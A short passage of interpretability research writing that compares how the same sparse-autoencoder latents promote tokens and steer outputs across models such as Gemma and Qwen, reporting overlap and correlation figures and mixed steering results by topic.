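Ognev and colleagues amplified the same latent in two models and compared the 30 tokens it promoted most in each. The median overlap was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This underestimates the similarity, because the models may express a concept in different words. For example, a latent for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen. Arad and colleagues' input and output scores measure how closely a latent's triggers and effects, respectively, match the tokens it promotes. These scores had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.48 between models.

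Steering gave a similarly mixed result. Amplifying a latent for geology moved all four models towards that subject, and latents for religion and war reporting worked in three. Latents for month names and citation years did not steer any model at any strength, although they fired on the same tokens in all four. A model can still use a latent that fails to steer it, as Arad and colleagues' latent for the word "primary" showed. Researchers could test whether each model uses a latent by removing it on the same texts and comparing which predictions change.
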